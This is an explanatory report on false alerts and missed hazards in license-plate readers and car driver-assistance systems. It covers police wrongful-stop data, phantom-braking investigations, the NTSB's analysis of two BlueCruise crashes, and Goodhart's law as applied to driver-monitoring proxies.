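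In Los Angeles, several patrol cars at one scene can each receive an alert about the same plate. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covered 50,183 alerts from August and September 2025, involving 5,911 different plates. Officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches and then learned that the cars weren't stolen. In those months, alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen cars, so there was about one alert based on a bad record for every two recoveries.

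404 Media treated these 161 alerts as 161 stops, but the review doesn't report how many of the drivers police pulled over. Its data also can't be used to calculate a full false-alert rate, because the recorded outcome for 4,575 of the 5,911 plates is "no action taken", which the software also enters when an officer selects nothing. According to the review, officers used high-risk tactics, which include drawing their weapons, in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in an arrest.

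The best numbers on wrongful stops come from Oak Park, Illinois. An oversight committee's analysis, published by the Village of Oak Park (2024), covers 37 confirmed stops that followed Flock alerts. Police made 32 of them because a car was listed as stolen. The state's data was wrong in 15 of those cases, which is 47% of the stolen-car stops and 41% of all the stops. Local opponents of the cameras, in *Zine analyzes Flock ALPR cameras in Oak Park, IL*, give a similar figure of 40%, which includes officers' errors. The Institute for Justice looked at several of the village's reports and found that, in a typical period, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops.

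These percentages come from very few stops. In the second half of 2024, Oak Park police made two stops from Flock data, so a single bad record would have changed the rate by 50 percentage points. The cameras were scanning more than 300,000 plates a month, so a wrongful-stop rate of 40% doesn't mean that an ordinary driver in Oak Park was likely to be stopped.

Roseville's staff could reject a misread by looking at the photograph. That check would not have helped in Oak Park, where the photograph matched the record but the record was wrong. Because careful visual checks remove misreads, bad records should make up a larger share of mistaken stops than of mistaken alerts.

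Seattle's review supports the same conclusion. The inspector general's office examined 89 randomly chosen police reports that involved the patrol-car readers. Officers had followed the rules for verifying alerts in 82, and in four there was no sign that anyone had checked before acting. The office found two mistaken stops, neither caused by a misread. In one, officers confirmed the alert with a dispatcher and held the driver at gunpoint, then discovered that someone had put the stolen car's plate on the driver's car, which was the same make, model and color. In the other, the car had been stolen and recovered, but nobody had reported the recovery yet. These figures don't give a wrongful-stop rate, because the sample includes only written reports and a short mistaken stop may not produce one.

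### Do the cameras help to solve crimes?

A police department might accept many false alerts if the true ones led to enough recovered cars and arrests. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report* (2025) credits plate readers with a role in 208 arrests and the recovery of 223 stolen vehicles in a year. These totals don't show how many of those cars and suspects police would have found without the readers. Estimating that requires a comparison with places or patrols that had none.

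In Arizona, a four-car auto-theft unit worked in high-theft areas, sometimes with plate readers and sometimes without. With the readers, the unit checked eight to ten times as many plates, got nearly three times as many hits and recovered twice as many vehicles, according to a notice in Criminal Justice Online (2015). Hits probably rose less than checks because officers who check plates by hand pick cars that already look suspicious.

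However, the cameras did not reduce theft. *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona*, which reports the experiment, found less auto theft two weeks after the unit checked plates by hand, but not after it used the readers. The researchers hadn't expected this. In another randomized experiment, described in the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *License Plate Recognition Technology*, patrols used readers in areas of two jurisdictions where car theft was common, and this had no detectable effect on theft either.

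Both experiments are more than a decade old and tested readers on patrol cars. Most of the current argument is about fixed cameras, which monitor a road all day. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, compared 216 agencies that installed fixed cameras at different times with agencies that had none. They report in City Journal that vehicle thefts fell by about 11% in the year after the first camera went live, relative to agencies without them. Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount, so a general decline in crime is a less likely explanation.

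This is the best evidence so far that fixed cameras deter car theft, but it is weaker than a randomized trial because police departments chose when to install the cameras, and some did so as part of a wider push against car theft. The share of thefts that police solved by arrest rose by about 16%, but the rise began a few months before the cameras went live, so the cameras can't explain all of it. The share was also low to begin with. Nationally, police solved 8.2% of reported vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, and a 16% increase would bring that to about 9.5%.

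Earlier studies of fixed cameras are less encouraging. The Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a libertarian critique, reviews several. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police seemed to solve more car thefts and robberies in areas with many cameras, but the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance once researchers adjusted for differences between the cases. In Atlantic City, shootings, car thefts and property crime fell after the camera network grew, but the city had started another crime program in the same month. Drawing on the wider research, the National Policing Institute says that readers can help police recover more stolen cars and make more arrests for car theft, but it finds the evidence on preventing crime mixed.

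More than 40% of the nearly 700 agencies that Flock Safety surveyed said the company's technology had been involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. Flock's *Independent Study* (2026) presents this survey alongside research by Mourtgos and Adams, who found no detectable increase in the share of stolen cars recovered. They did find that the cars police recovered came back about six hours sooner. Flock says it gave Mourtgos and Adams its installation data but did not fund or shape their research.

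Both results can be true. Most recovered cars turn up abandoned or crashed, or their owners find them. A camera may photograph such a car before it is found, and police can reasonably say the camera was involved, even if they would have recovered the car without it.

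## Why do cars brake for nothing and miss real hazards?

Braking software has only a second or two to decide. If it waits for stronger evidence, it will brake for fewer shadows but hit more stopped cars, and only better sensing reduces both errors.

### How sure should a car be before it brakes?

Suppose the software estimates that the car will hit something with probability *p* unless it brakes. C_false is the harm from a needless stop, including the driver's fright and the risk that the car behind won't stop in time. C_miss is the harm from a missed hazard, including damage, injuries and deaths. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions cause no harm.

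If the car brakes, it makes a mistake only when there was no hazard, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it doesn't brake, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when

**p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)**

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, a car should brake whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. Of the stops it made right at that threshold, 50 out of 51 would be needless, but the other would prevent a crash as bad as those 50 stops combined.

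In practice, the harm from a needless stop or a missed hazard changes from moment to moment. A needless stop is more dangerous with a truck close behind, so the threshold for braking should be higher. If it is too late to avoid the crash, braking prevents only part of the harm, and C_miss should include only that part. A car still far from a possible hazard can wait a tenth of a second for more data with little added risk, which is a good reason not to brake at the first faint sign. The rule also works only if the software's estimate is a real probability, and like the confidence scores of plate readers, it may not be.

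The number of hazards a car misses depends on both the threshold and how well its sensors separate hazards from harmless scenes. In a made-up example, a car meets one million scenes, of which 1,000 are real hazards, and its software gives each scene a danger score. With a weak sensor, harmless scenes score 0 on average and hazards score 2. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap a good deal. A better sensor raises the average for hazards to 4. In the table's last column, a needless stop counts as 1 and a miss as 50.

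| Sensor | Car brakes above a score of | Needless stops | Missed hazards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 22,700 | 500 | 47,700 |
| Weak | 2.5 | 6,200 | 691 | 40,800 |
| Weak | 3 | 1,300 | 841 | 43,400 |
| Better | 2.75 | 3,000 | 106 | 8,300 |

With the weak sensor, every change that removes needless stops adds missed hazards. Expected loss is lowest when the car brakes at scores of 2.5 or higher. At a score of 2.5, the chance of a collision is about 2%, as the rule requires. The car still misses 69% of hazards with this threshold. Hazards score 2 on average, but they are as rare here as wanted cars are in traffic, so most scenes with a score of 2 are harmless. The better sensor cuts needless stops by about half and missed hazards by about 85%.

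When a car hits an obstacle without braking, we can't tell from the crash alone whether its braking threshold was the best one for a poor sensor or gave too little weight to missed hazards.

### Braking for nothing

In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating phantom braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It closed the case, PE22002, on June 29, 2026. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to NHTSA and 25,731 reports from Tesla, which together cover 25,900 incidents after duplicates are removed. NHTSA identified no crashes.

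Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. That ranges from ordinary braking, at 10 mph over three seconds, to close to the hardest braking a car can manage on a dry road, at 20 mph in one second. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

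In mid-2021, Tesla had switched these models from radar and cameras to cameras alone. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's data fitted the timing of this change, but it did not conclude that removing the radar had caused the braking. The link is plausible because a shadow can look like an object in a camera image but returns no radar echo, which gives a car with both sensors a reason to ignore it. Complaints also rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and media reports, which suggests that publicity affected how many drivers complained.

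Tesla released two software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably explain part of the decline, although drivers may also have stopped reporting a fault they had grown used to. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

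The agency treats Tesla's problem as cruise-control braking, which is separate from automatic emergency braking (AEB). It happened only while drivers were using cruise control or a system built on it, such as Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. AEB is active whether or not those systems are on, and in these cars it gives an audible and a visual warning.

In Honda's case, the fault was in the automatic emergency braking itself, which the company calls the Collision Mitigation Braking System. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about 2017–2022 CR-Vs and 2018–2022 Accords when it upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis (EA24002). Of these, 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Including reports from Honda and other sources, there were 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to the fault.

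Honda told the agency that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. On July 24, 2026, Honda told dealers to install new software. Its service bulletin, American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), attributes unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues." This makes customer misunderstanding a much weaker explanation, at least for the cars the bulletin covers, which are 2018 to 2020 Accords and most 2017 to 2019 CR-Vs. The bulletin does not cover the later model years under investigation.

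In January 2025, NHTSA opened another engineering analysis, EA25002, of needless automatic emergency braking. The agency's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 106 complaints behind the analysis.

The most serious reports concern heavy trucks. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes an engineering analysis, EA25006, of about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks made by Daimler Truck North America. The agency reviewed 347 reports, including 24 that involved a crash, 13 that alleged an injury and one that involved a death, although a table in the same document lists zero deaths. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph.

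About 7% of the Daimler reports involved a crash, compared with none of the Tesla incidents. One likely reason is that AEB brakes harder than cruise control usually does. Another is that trucking companies may report a needless stop mainly when it causes damage.

The trucks also allow a rare comparison between products, because Daimler offered three versions of its own Detroit Assurance braking system and a rival system, Wabco's OnGuard, on the same models in the same years. The three Detroit Assurance versions had similar failure rates, while OnGuard had a significantly lower rate of claims. OnGuard may be better at recognizing obstacles, or it may have a higher threshold for braking, in which case it would miss more real hazards. To tell these explanations apart, NHTSA would need to compare how often the systems fail to brake when they should.

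### Two crashes with stopped cars

Ford knowingly accepted one kind of miss to avoid phantom braking. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E does not slow for a stationary vehicle unless its sensors have previously registered that vehicle as moving. Ford told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge supports. These are a greater risk at high speed because the car has to react from farther away, where it is more likely to pick out the wrong object.

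Above that speed, only AEB can brake for a car that has been stationary all along. In two crashes eight days apart, Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit such cars at more than 70 mph, and AEB did not respond in either crash.

The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10, and investigators could not establish why. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the legal limit. The night was clear, the road was lit and the Honda's hazard lights were probably flashing. A woman driving a Chevrolet without cruise control came up behind the Honda, quickly changed lanes and got past. About 5 to 15 seconds later, the Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and overturned it. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver, who had been following directions on the center screen to a charging station,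 had minor injuries.

The Ford's automatic emergency braking was on, but it never sent a braking command. Investigators could not find out what the radar and forward camera had detected, because the computer that should have saved the data recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the impact might have cut the computer's power.

The second crash, in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, is much better documented. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around the two cars, lost control and hit the barriers farther on. The Ford, traveling at 72.4 mph, then struck the Elantra and drove it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.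 The Ford's driver, who had been drinking and was probably using a phone, had minor injuries.

The Ford saved its sensor readings five times a second. These are the entries for the vehicle that the combined radar and camera system placed ahead of it:

| Seconds before impact | Recorded ahead of the Ford |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | A moving vehicle about 233 feet ahead and 15 to 16 feet to the right |
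| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 | A stationary vehicle 26 feet ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0 | The same vehicle; request for a collision warning |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis. For the next second, the record shows "no vehicle" in the Ford's path, which is supposed to mean that the system has detected none within 492 feet. But at that speed, the Elantra was only about 209 feet away two seconds before impact.

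When the combined system detected the Elantra, it gave the detection a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking requires a 5, while the collision warning has no minimum. The camera's software never reported a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from the radar alone. Radar also picks up echoes from bridges and other fixed structures, so manufacturers hesitate to have cars brake hard based on radar alone. The software requested the warning in the last fifth of a second before the crash, too late for any driver to react.

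Yet the camera captured the Elantra. A low-resolution picture saved one second before impact shows a car about 100 feet ahead in the left lane, with what looks like a person beside it. The software didn't classify what was in the image as a threat.

Ford's requirement of top confidence can't be judged too strict by comparing it directly with a threshold of 2%, because a 5 on Ford's scale is not a probability. Relaxing the requirement at the moment of detection would have made little difference anyway. Full braking takes about 0.2 seconds to build up and slows a car by about 22 mph each second. If the Ford had braked as soon as it detected the Elantra, it would have lost only about 7 mph and hit the car at around 65.

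Earlier detection would have helped much more. According to the NTSB, a car at 74 mph that begins emergency braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle hits it at about 39 mph. The board cites an analysis of American crash data by Doecke and others, in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. At the Ford's speed, a car covers 146 feet in about 1.4 seconds, so detecting the Elantra one second sooner could have made the crash far less deadly. The Prius driver, who was on foot, would still have been in great danger.

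The threshold may have mattered at an earlier stage. If the software was discarding faint echoes as probable roadside objects, a looser filter might have detected the Elantra sooner, but also more bridges and signs. We can't tell from the saved data, which cover only two seconds and only the one vehicle the software placed directly ahead.

Ford told investigators that it would not expect any current radar-and-camera AEB to brake for a stationary car at such speeds at night. Ford has an interest in saying so, but the board also concluded that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of the cars' systems. Human drivers were able to avoid the stopped cars, as those in the Chevrolet and the Genesis did, though the Genesis crashed afterwards.

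Speeding made the Philadelphia crash harder to prevent. At the 45 mph limit, the Elantra would have been in view for nearly 8 seconds instead of about 5, and the cruise control's rule against slowing for stationary vehicles would not have applied. The board thinks the collision warning and automatic emergency braking would have been more likely to help at that speed.

### Pedestrians and crossing traffic

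The Mach-E's pedestrian detection works only up to 50 mph, so at 72 mph it offered no protection to the man standing beside the Elantra. Even at city speeds, automatic emergency braking has trouble with pedestrians at night, because they reflect radar more weakly than cars do and the system has to rely mostly on its camera in poor light.

AAA, an American motoring organization, tested 2024 and 2025 models by driving them at 25 mph toward a dummy of an adult crossing the road at a right angle (AAA, 2025). It ran the tests by day and by night, with the dummy in either ordinary clothes or a high-visibility outfit. High-visibility clothing matters to tow-truck drivers and other roadside workers. An average of 23 of them were struck and killed each year from 2020 to 2024, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. Greg Brannon, who directs AAA's automotive engineering research, said recent improvements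 in pedestrian braking were promising but more work remained, since most pedestrian deaths happen at night.

In NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models, automatic emergency braking also had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

Intersections are difficult because the evidence that separates a turning car from a passing one arrives only in the last moments. An oncoming car in its own lane is harmless until it turns, and a system that braked for every oncoming car would make driving impossible. T-bone crashes and left turns in front of oncoming cars accounted for 39.2% of deaths in a large class of two-car crashes from 2016 to 2020, according to AAA's *Braking Bad* (2022).

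In that year's tests, AEB prevented none of the intersection crashes. It did much better against a stationary car at 30 mph, but at 40 mph it avoided only about 30% of crashes, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2022). Later tests show clear progress. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking* compares 2024 models with cars from 2017 and 2018, and Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) describes tests of four 2026 models at intersections.

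| Cars | Hazard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four models tested in 2022 | Stationary car, approached at 30 mph | No crash in 17 of 20 runs |
| Four models tested in 2022 | Stationary car, approached at 40 mph | No crash in about 30% of runs |
| Four models tested in 2022 | Crossing or oncoming car at an intersection | Crash in every run |
| 2017–18 models | Car ahead, at up to 35 mph | No crash in 51% of runs |
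| 2024 models | Car ahead, at up to 35 mph | No crash in any run |
| Four 2026 models | Standard left-turn tests | No crash with any of the four |
| Four 2026 models | Oncoming car turns into their path | Three of the four crashed |

AEB could make even the crashes in the table less severe. In the three failed runs at 30 mph in 2022, the cars had slowed by an average of 86% before they hit the target.

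The 2026 results best show what AEB still lacks. All four cars passed the standardized tests, but three failed when the other car made the turn. Four cars are a small sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest that improvements in avoiding one kind of intersection crash don't reliably carry over to another.

### Following and losing lane lines

Steering systems make both kinds of error too. The software fits a curve to each painted line the camera detects and uses the curves to work out how far the car is from the middle of the lane and which way the road bends. It then steers to correct the car's position. The simplest form, which the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Your auto’s safety net* calls lane keeping assistance, steers only when the car nears or crosses a line.

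Worn paint, snow or glare can hide a lane line from the camera. A strip of tar or an old marking can look like a current lane line. Radar can't check these readings because it doesn't detect paint. When one line disappears, the software can steer by the other, briefly follow its last estimate or give control back to the driver. Each choice can go wrong, and the first two are more dangerous where the road divides.

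In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was approaching a point in Mountain View, California, where lanes split off for another highway. It steered out of its lane into the paved triangle between the two roads and hit the barrier at the far end at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The lines along the sides of such a triangle can look much like lane edges. In its 2020 report, the NTSB attributed the steering to the limits of Autopilot and found that the driver, who was probably playing a game on a phone, had not corrected it. Neither the collision warning nor automatic emergency braking responded to the stationary barrier.

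Ford deals with the problem partly by restricting where the system works. BlueCruise needs visible lines on both sides of the lane, and its hands-free mode is unavailable on roads with sharp curves or unusually narrow lanes. If the car no longer meets the conditions for hands-free driving, it can switch to a mode in which the driver must hold the wheel. The Ford in the San Antonio crash had made this switch twice in ten minutes earlier in the trip, and both times the driver took the wheel within two seconds.

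In the last seconds before both BlueCruise crashes, the steering worked as intended. In Philadelphia, a construction project had moved the lanes sideways, narrowed them to 11 feet and tightened the curve, but the new lines were bright and the Ford stayed in its lane until it hit the Elantra. Good lane-keeping doesn't prevent that kind of crash and can keep a car on course for an obstacle the braking system has missed.

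This may help explain why partial automation has not shown the same safety benefit as AEB. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as AEB and lane departure warning. According to the NTSB's account of the research, adding partial automation did not lower the crash rate. The cars were from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems could perform differently.

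### Does automatic braking prevent more crashes than it causes?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) almost certainly reduces crashes, at least rear-end ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that it cuts police-reported rear-end crashes by 50%, and a reprint of *Braking Bad* repeats that figure. AEB handles rear-end crashes best, so the estimate shouldn't be applied to crashes at intersections or with pedestrians.

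Needless braking reduces the benefit when another driver runs into the car that braked. The Honda and Daimler investigations together found 71 possible crashes, over several years and a very large number of vehicles. Drivers don't report every crash to the regulator or the manufacturer, so the real number is probably higher. But it would have to be far higher to outweigh a halving of one of the most common types of crash.

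Driverless taxis offer some evidence that better systems can reduce both errors. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, the Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. If they had avoided hitting others only by braking at every doubtful shape, they would probably have been rear-ended more often. Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as well as radar and cameras. They also do all of the driving, so their sensors alone may not explain the result, and it doesn't apply directly to cars that assist a human driver.

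Carmakers have now kept their 2016 promise on AEB for heavy pickups and vans as well, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The current dispute is about how well the systems must work. A 2024 federal rule requires AEB to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The agency also asked for data on false braking and the dangers it creates.

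*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group that calls the two-year delay unnecessary and says it puts road users at risk. Because most new cars already have AEB, the delay would lead only to the crashes that the stricter systems would have prevented in that time. NHTSA has to weigh those crashes against the needless stops that carmakers might cause if they met the deadline by lowering their braking thresholds before their sensors had improved. The evidence on crashes prevented is much better than the evidence on needless stops, which comes mostly from drivers who chose to complain.

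## Were these systems built and tested for the wrong objective?

Safety organizations rate automatic emergency braking (AEB) on a test track because they can't measure in advance how many crashes a car will avoid. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes because it can't observe attention directly. A plate reader uses a text match as a sign that police want the car. These are all proxy objectives, and a system can do well on any of them while doing badly at the goal behind it.

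### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, lists four ways this can happen, taken from work by Manheim and Garrabrant. *Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the highest scores are partly luck. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will end up with some tall people who can't play. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when people push the proxy so far that its relationship with the goal no longer holds.

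*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Changing the proxy may then not change the goal, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). Attentive drivers tend to keep a hand on the wheel, but making a bored driver hold the wheel may not make them attentive. In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody games the proxy, as when a driver attaches a weight to the wheel so that the car registers a hand.

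The damage depends on how large the rare, extreme errors are. Suppose a car's test score M is the sum of its true safety G and a discrepancy D, all measured from their averages:

**M = G + D**

If G and D are independent and follow bell curves with variances σ²_G and σ²_D, a car with a score of m has an expected true safety of

**m × σ²_G ÷ (σ²_G + σ²_D)**

With equal variances, a car that scores 10 points above average is about 5 points safer than average. A higher score still means a safer car, but the difference in safety is smaller than the difference in score. But if D is usually small and occasionally enormous (a heavy tail), the very highest scores come mostly from D, so choosing the cars with those scores does little for safety.

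El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. This did not change the nature of the effect when both had light tails, but the paper also gives an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimization occurs. Independence would be a poor assumption for drivers, since those who most want to look away have the most reason to fool the sensor.

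### Wrong target, changed conditions or noise?

After a failure, an investigator can first ask whether the harm would have happened even with a perfect sensor. If so, sensor noise was not the main cause. The investigator can then check whether the system works in the conditions it was built for.

| Diagnosis | Evidence for it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The target was wrong | The harm occurs even when the system measures its target perfectly in familiar conditions | Measure something else, or score it differently |
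| The target was right but conditions changed | The system works in the old conditions and fails in the new ones | Train and test it in the new conditions, or keep it out of them |
| The measurement was noisy | The harm disappears with a clearer image or a better sensor | Improve the sensor or combine several readings |

Every engineered system uses proxies, so finding one behind an accident explains little by itself. A thermostat measures the air at one spot on a wall, but nobody calls a cold bedroom a case of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law helps explain an accident only if optimization or gaming widened the gap between the proxy and the goal. Signs of that would be scores that rise without progress toward the goal, or people who change their behavior to suit the measure.

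### Gaze as a proxy for attention

Ford's driver monitoring system counts a gaze at the windshield as attention to the road. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarts the five-second count toward an alert. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds, or 96% of the time, and never get an alert.

The driver in the San Antonio crash behaved somewhat like this. In the last five seconds, according to the NTSB, he looked at the center screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2. (Elsewhere in its report, the board says he looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total, but these glances add up to one second.) The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to carmakers designing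 such screens.

Glances this short are probably not enough to notice an unexpected stopped car. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments by Wolfe and others in which people tried to spot hazards in short driving clips. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to be right 80% of the time, and older viewers needed a little under half a second. But half of those clips contained a hazard. In a later experiment only 1% did, which is more like ordinary driving, and viewers missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards.

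Ford's rule measured the wrong thing. It tracked the driver's longest unbroken look away from the road, but the danger came from many looks away with almost no time watching the road in between. A better camera would not have helped, because the software already had a record of where he was looking. The system was also in familiar conditions, since Ford had approved that stretch of highway for hands-free driving. Gaze was still useful evidence, because a rule that added up his time looking away could have flagged him. Counting the two earlier alerts, the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

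It is harder to say whether he was gaming the system. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after looking away for at least five seconds. By the end he was looking up much more often, but very briefly. With only five seconds of detailed data, we can't tell whether he had learned how to prevent alerts or was checking the road as people do when they read directions.

The evidence of gaming is stronger in the Philadelphia crash. The Ford's system recorded the driver as looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone, which investigators said was at the top of the steering wheel.

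The NTSB reconstructed the scene with another Mach-E and another driver, matching the positions of the seat, steering column and driver's arms. Investigators asked the driver to look at markers on the windshield, markers on the dashboard just below it, and a phone held upright or sideways above the steering wheel. The system correctly classified a look at the dashboard as off the road, but it classified every look at the phone as a look at the windshield. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

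The camera correctly detected the direction of the driver's gaze, but that direction didn't reliably show what she was looking at. The NTSB thinks she probably held the phone in that direction to avoid alerts, having received one 26 seconds before the crash. If so, this was adversarial Goodhart, but the evidence is incomplete. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators never had access to the phone. The NTSB also estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19, against a legal limit of 0.08, so she might have failed to react even with her eyes on the road. Ford did not design the system to detect impairment.

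Europe already has stricter rules for these systems. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, gives its top ratings only to cars that track the driver's eyes. These cars must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The total resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The cars must also detect a phone held at several positions, including just below the driver's view through the windshield.

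The San Antonio driver's total was well over 10 seconds, but he might still have avoided the cumulative warning, because the data can't rule out that he looked at the road for two seconds somewhere in between. The three-second limit would at least have made his earlier alerts come sooner. A determined driver could still get around the European rule, as the NTSB describes it, by taking several short looks away that add up to just under 10 seconds and then watching the road for two. That driver would avoid the cumulative warning while looking elsewhere about 80% of the time, which is better than 96% but still inattentive.

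The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop one with SAE International, but SAE showed little interest. NHTSA has since said it has the expertise to develop a standard alone. In its report on the two crashes, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

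### Torque as a proxy for engagement

Many earlier systems measured driver engagement by torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Ford's BlueCruise still uses torque, along with gaze, in hands-on mode. If the sensor detects no force for 15 seconds, the driver sees a warning.

Torque is a worse proxy for attention than gaze. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while watching a film. Attaching a weight to the wheel is also a known way to fool a sensor that measures only force, and IIHS checks whether cars resist this trick when it rates their partial automation. This is the clearest case of gaming among the four proxies, because the weight produces the right signal with nobody holding the wheel. But the NTSB doesn't estimate how many drivers use the trick, so its contribution to crashes is unknown.

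Six carmakers relied on steering-wheel torque alone to judge whether drivers were engaged. After the 2018 crash in Mountain View, the NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation that they find a more effective method. The board considers five of the responses acceptable so far and one unacceptable. It regards Ford's combination of torque and gaze as an improvement.

Engineers can also try to keep drivers engaged instead of monitoring them. Some cars let the driver and the software steer together, which makes lane-centering less precise but keeps drivers more engaged, according to research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura that the NTSB cites. The NTSB also cites research by Reagan and colleagues, who found that drivers did considerably more tasks unrelated to driving with a newer system that steered for longer without a break than with an older one from the same maker.

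These findings suggest a less obvious way to pursue the wrong objective. An engineer who makes the steering smoother and more precise improves something that customers can feel and testers can measure. But if drivers respond by looking at their phones, the car may become less safe overall, which would be a strong Goodhart effect. Confirming this would require crash data, since more phone use doesn't always mean more crashes.

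### Did carmakers build for the tests?

Before the two fatal crashes, the 2022 Mach-E had done well in braking tests by NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which informs American buyers, and by IIHS and Euro NCAP. All three tested how the car responded to a stopped vehicle, but at much lower speeds than those of the crashes.

The last column below gives the distance from the obstacle at which the car must start braking to avoid it. It uses the NTSB's assumptions of full braking on a dry road, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up force.

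| Test or crash | Speed toward a stopped vehicle | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| NCAP and original IIHS tests of AEB | Up to 25 mph | 28 feet |
| Euro NCAP | Up to about 50 mph | 97 feet |
| San Antonio crash | 74.7 mph | 208 feet |

In San Antonio, the car would have had to recognize the Honda from more than seven times as far away as in the American tests, and about twice as far away as in the European test. A car can score well at 25 or 50 mph and still crash at 75. This suggests that the objective was right, since drivers do want cars to brake for stopped vehicles, but the conditions were outside the tested range.

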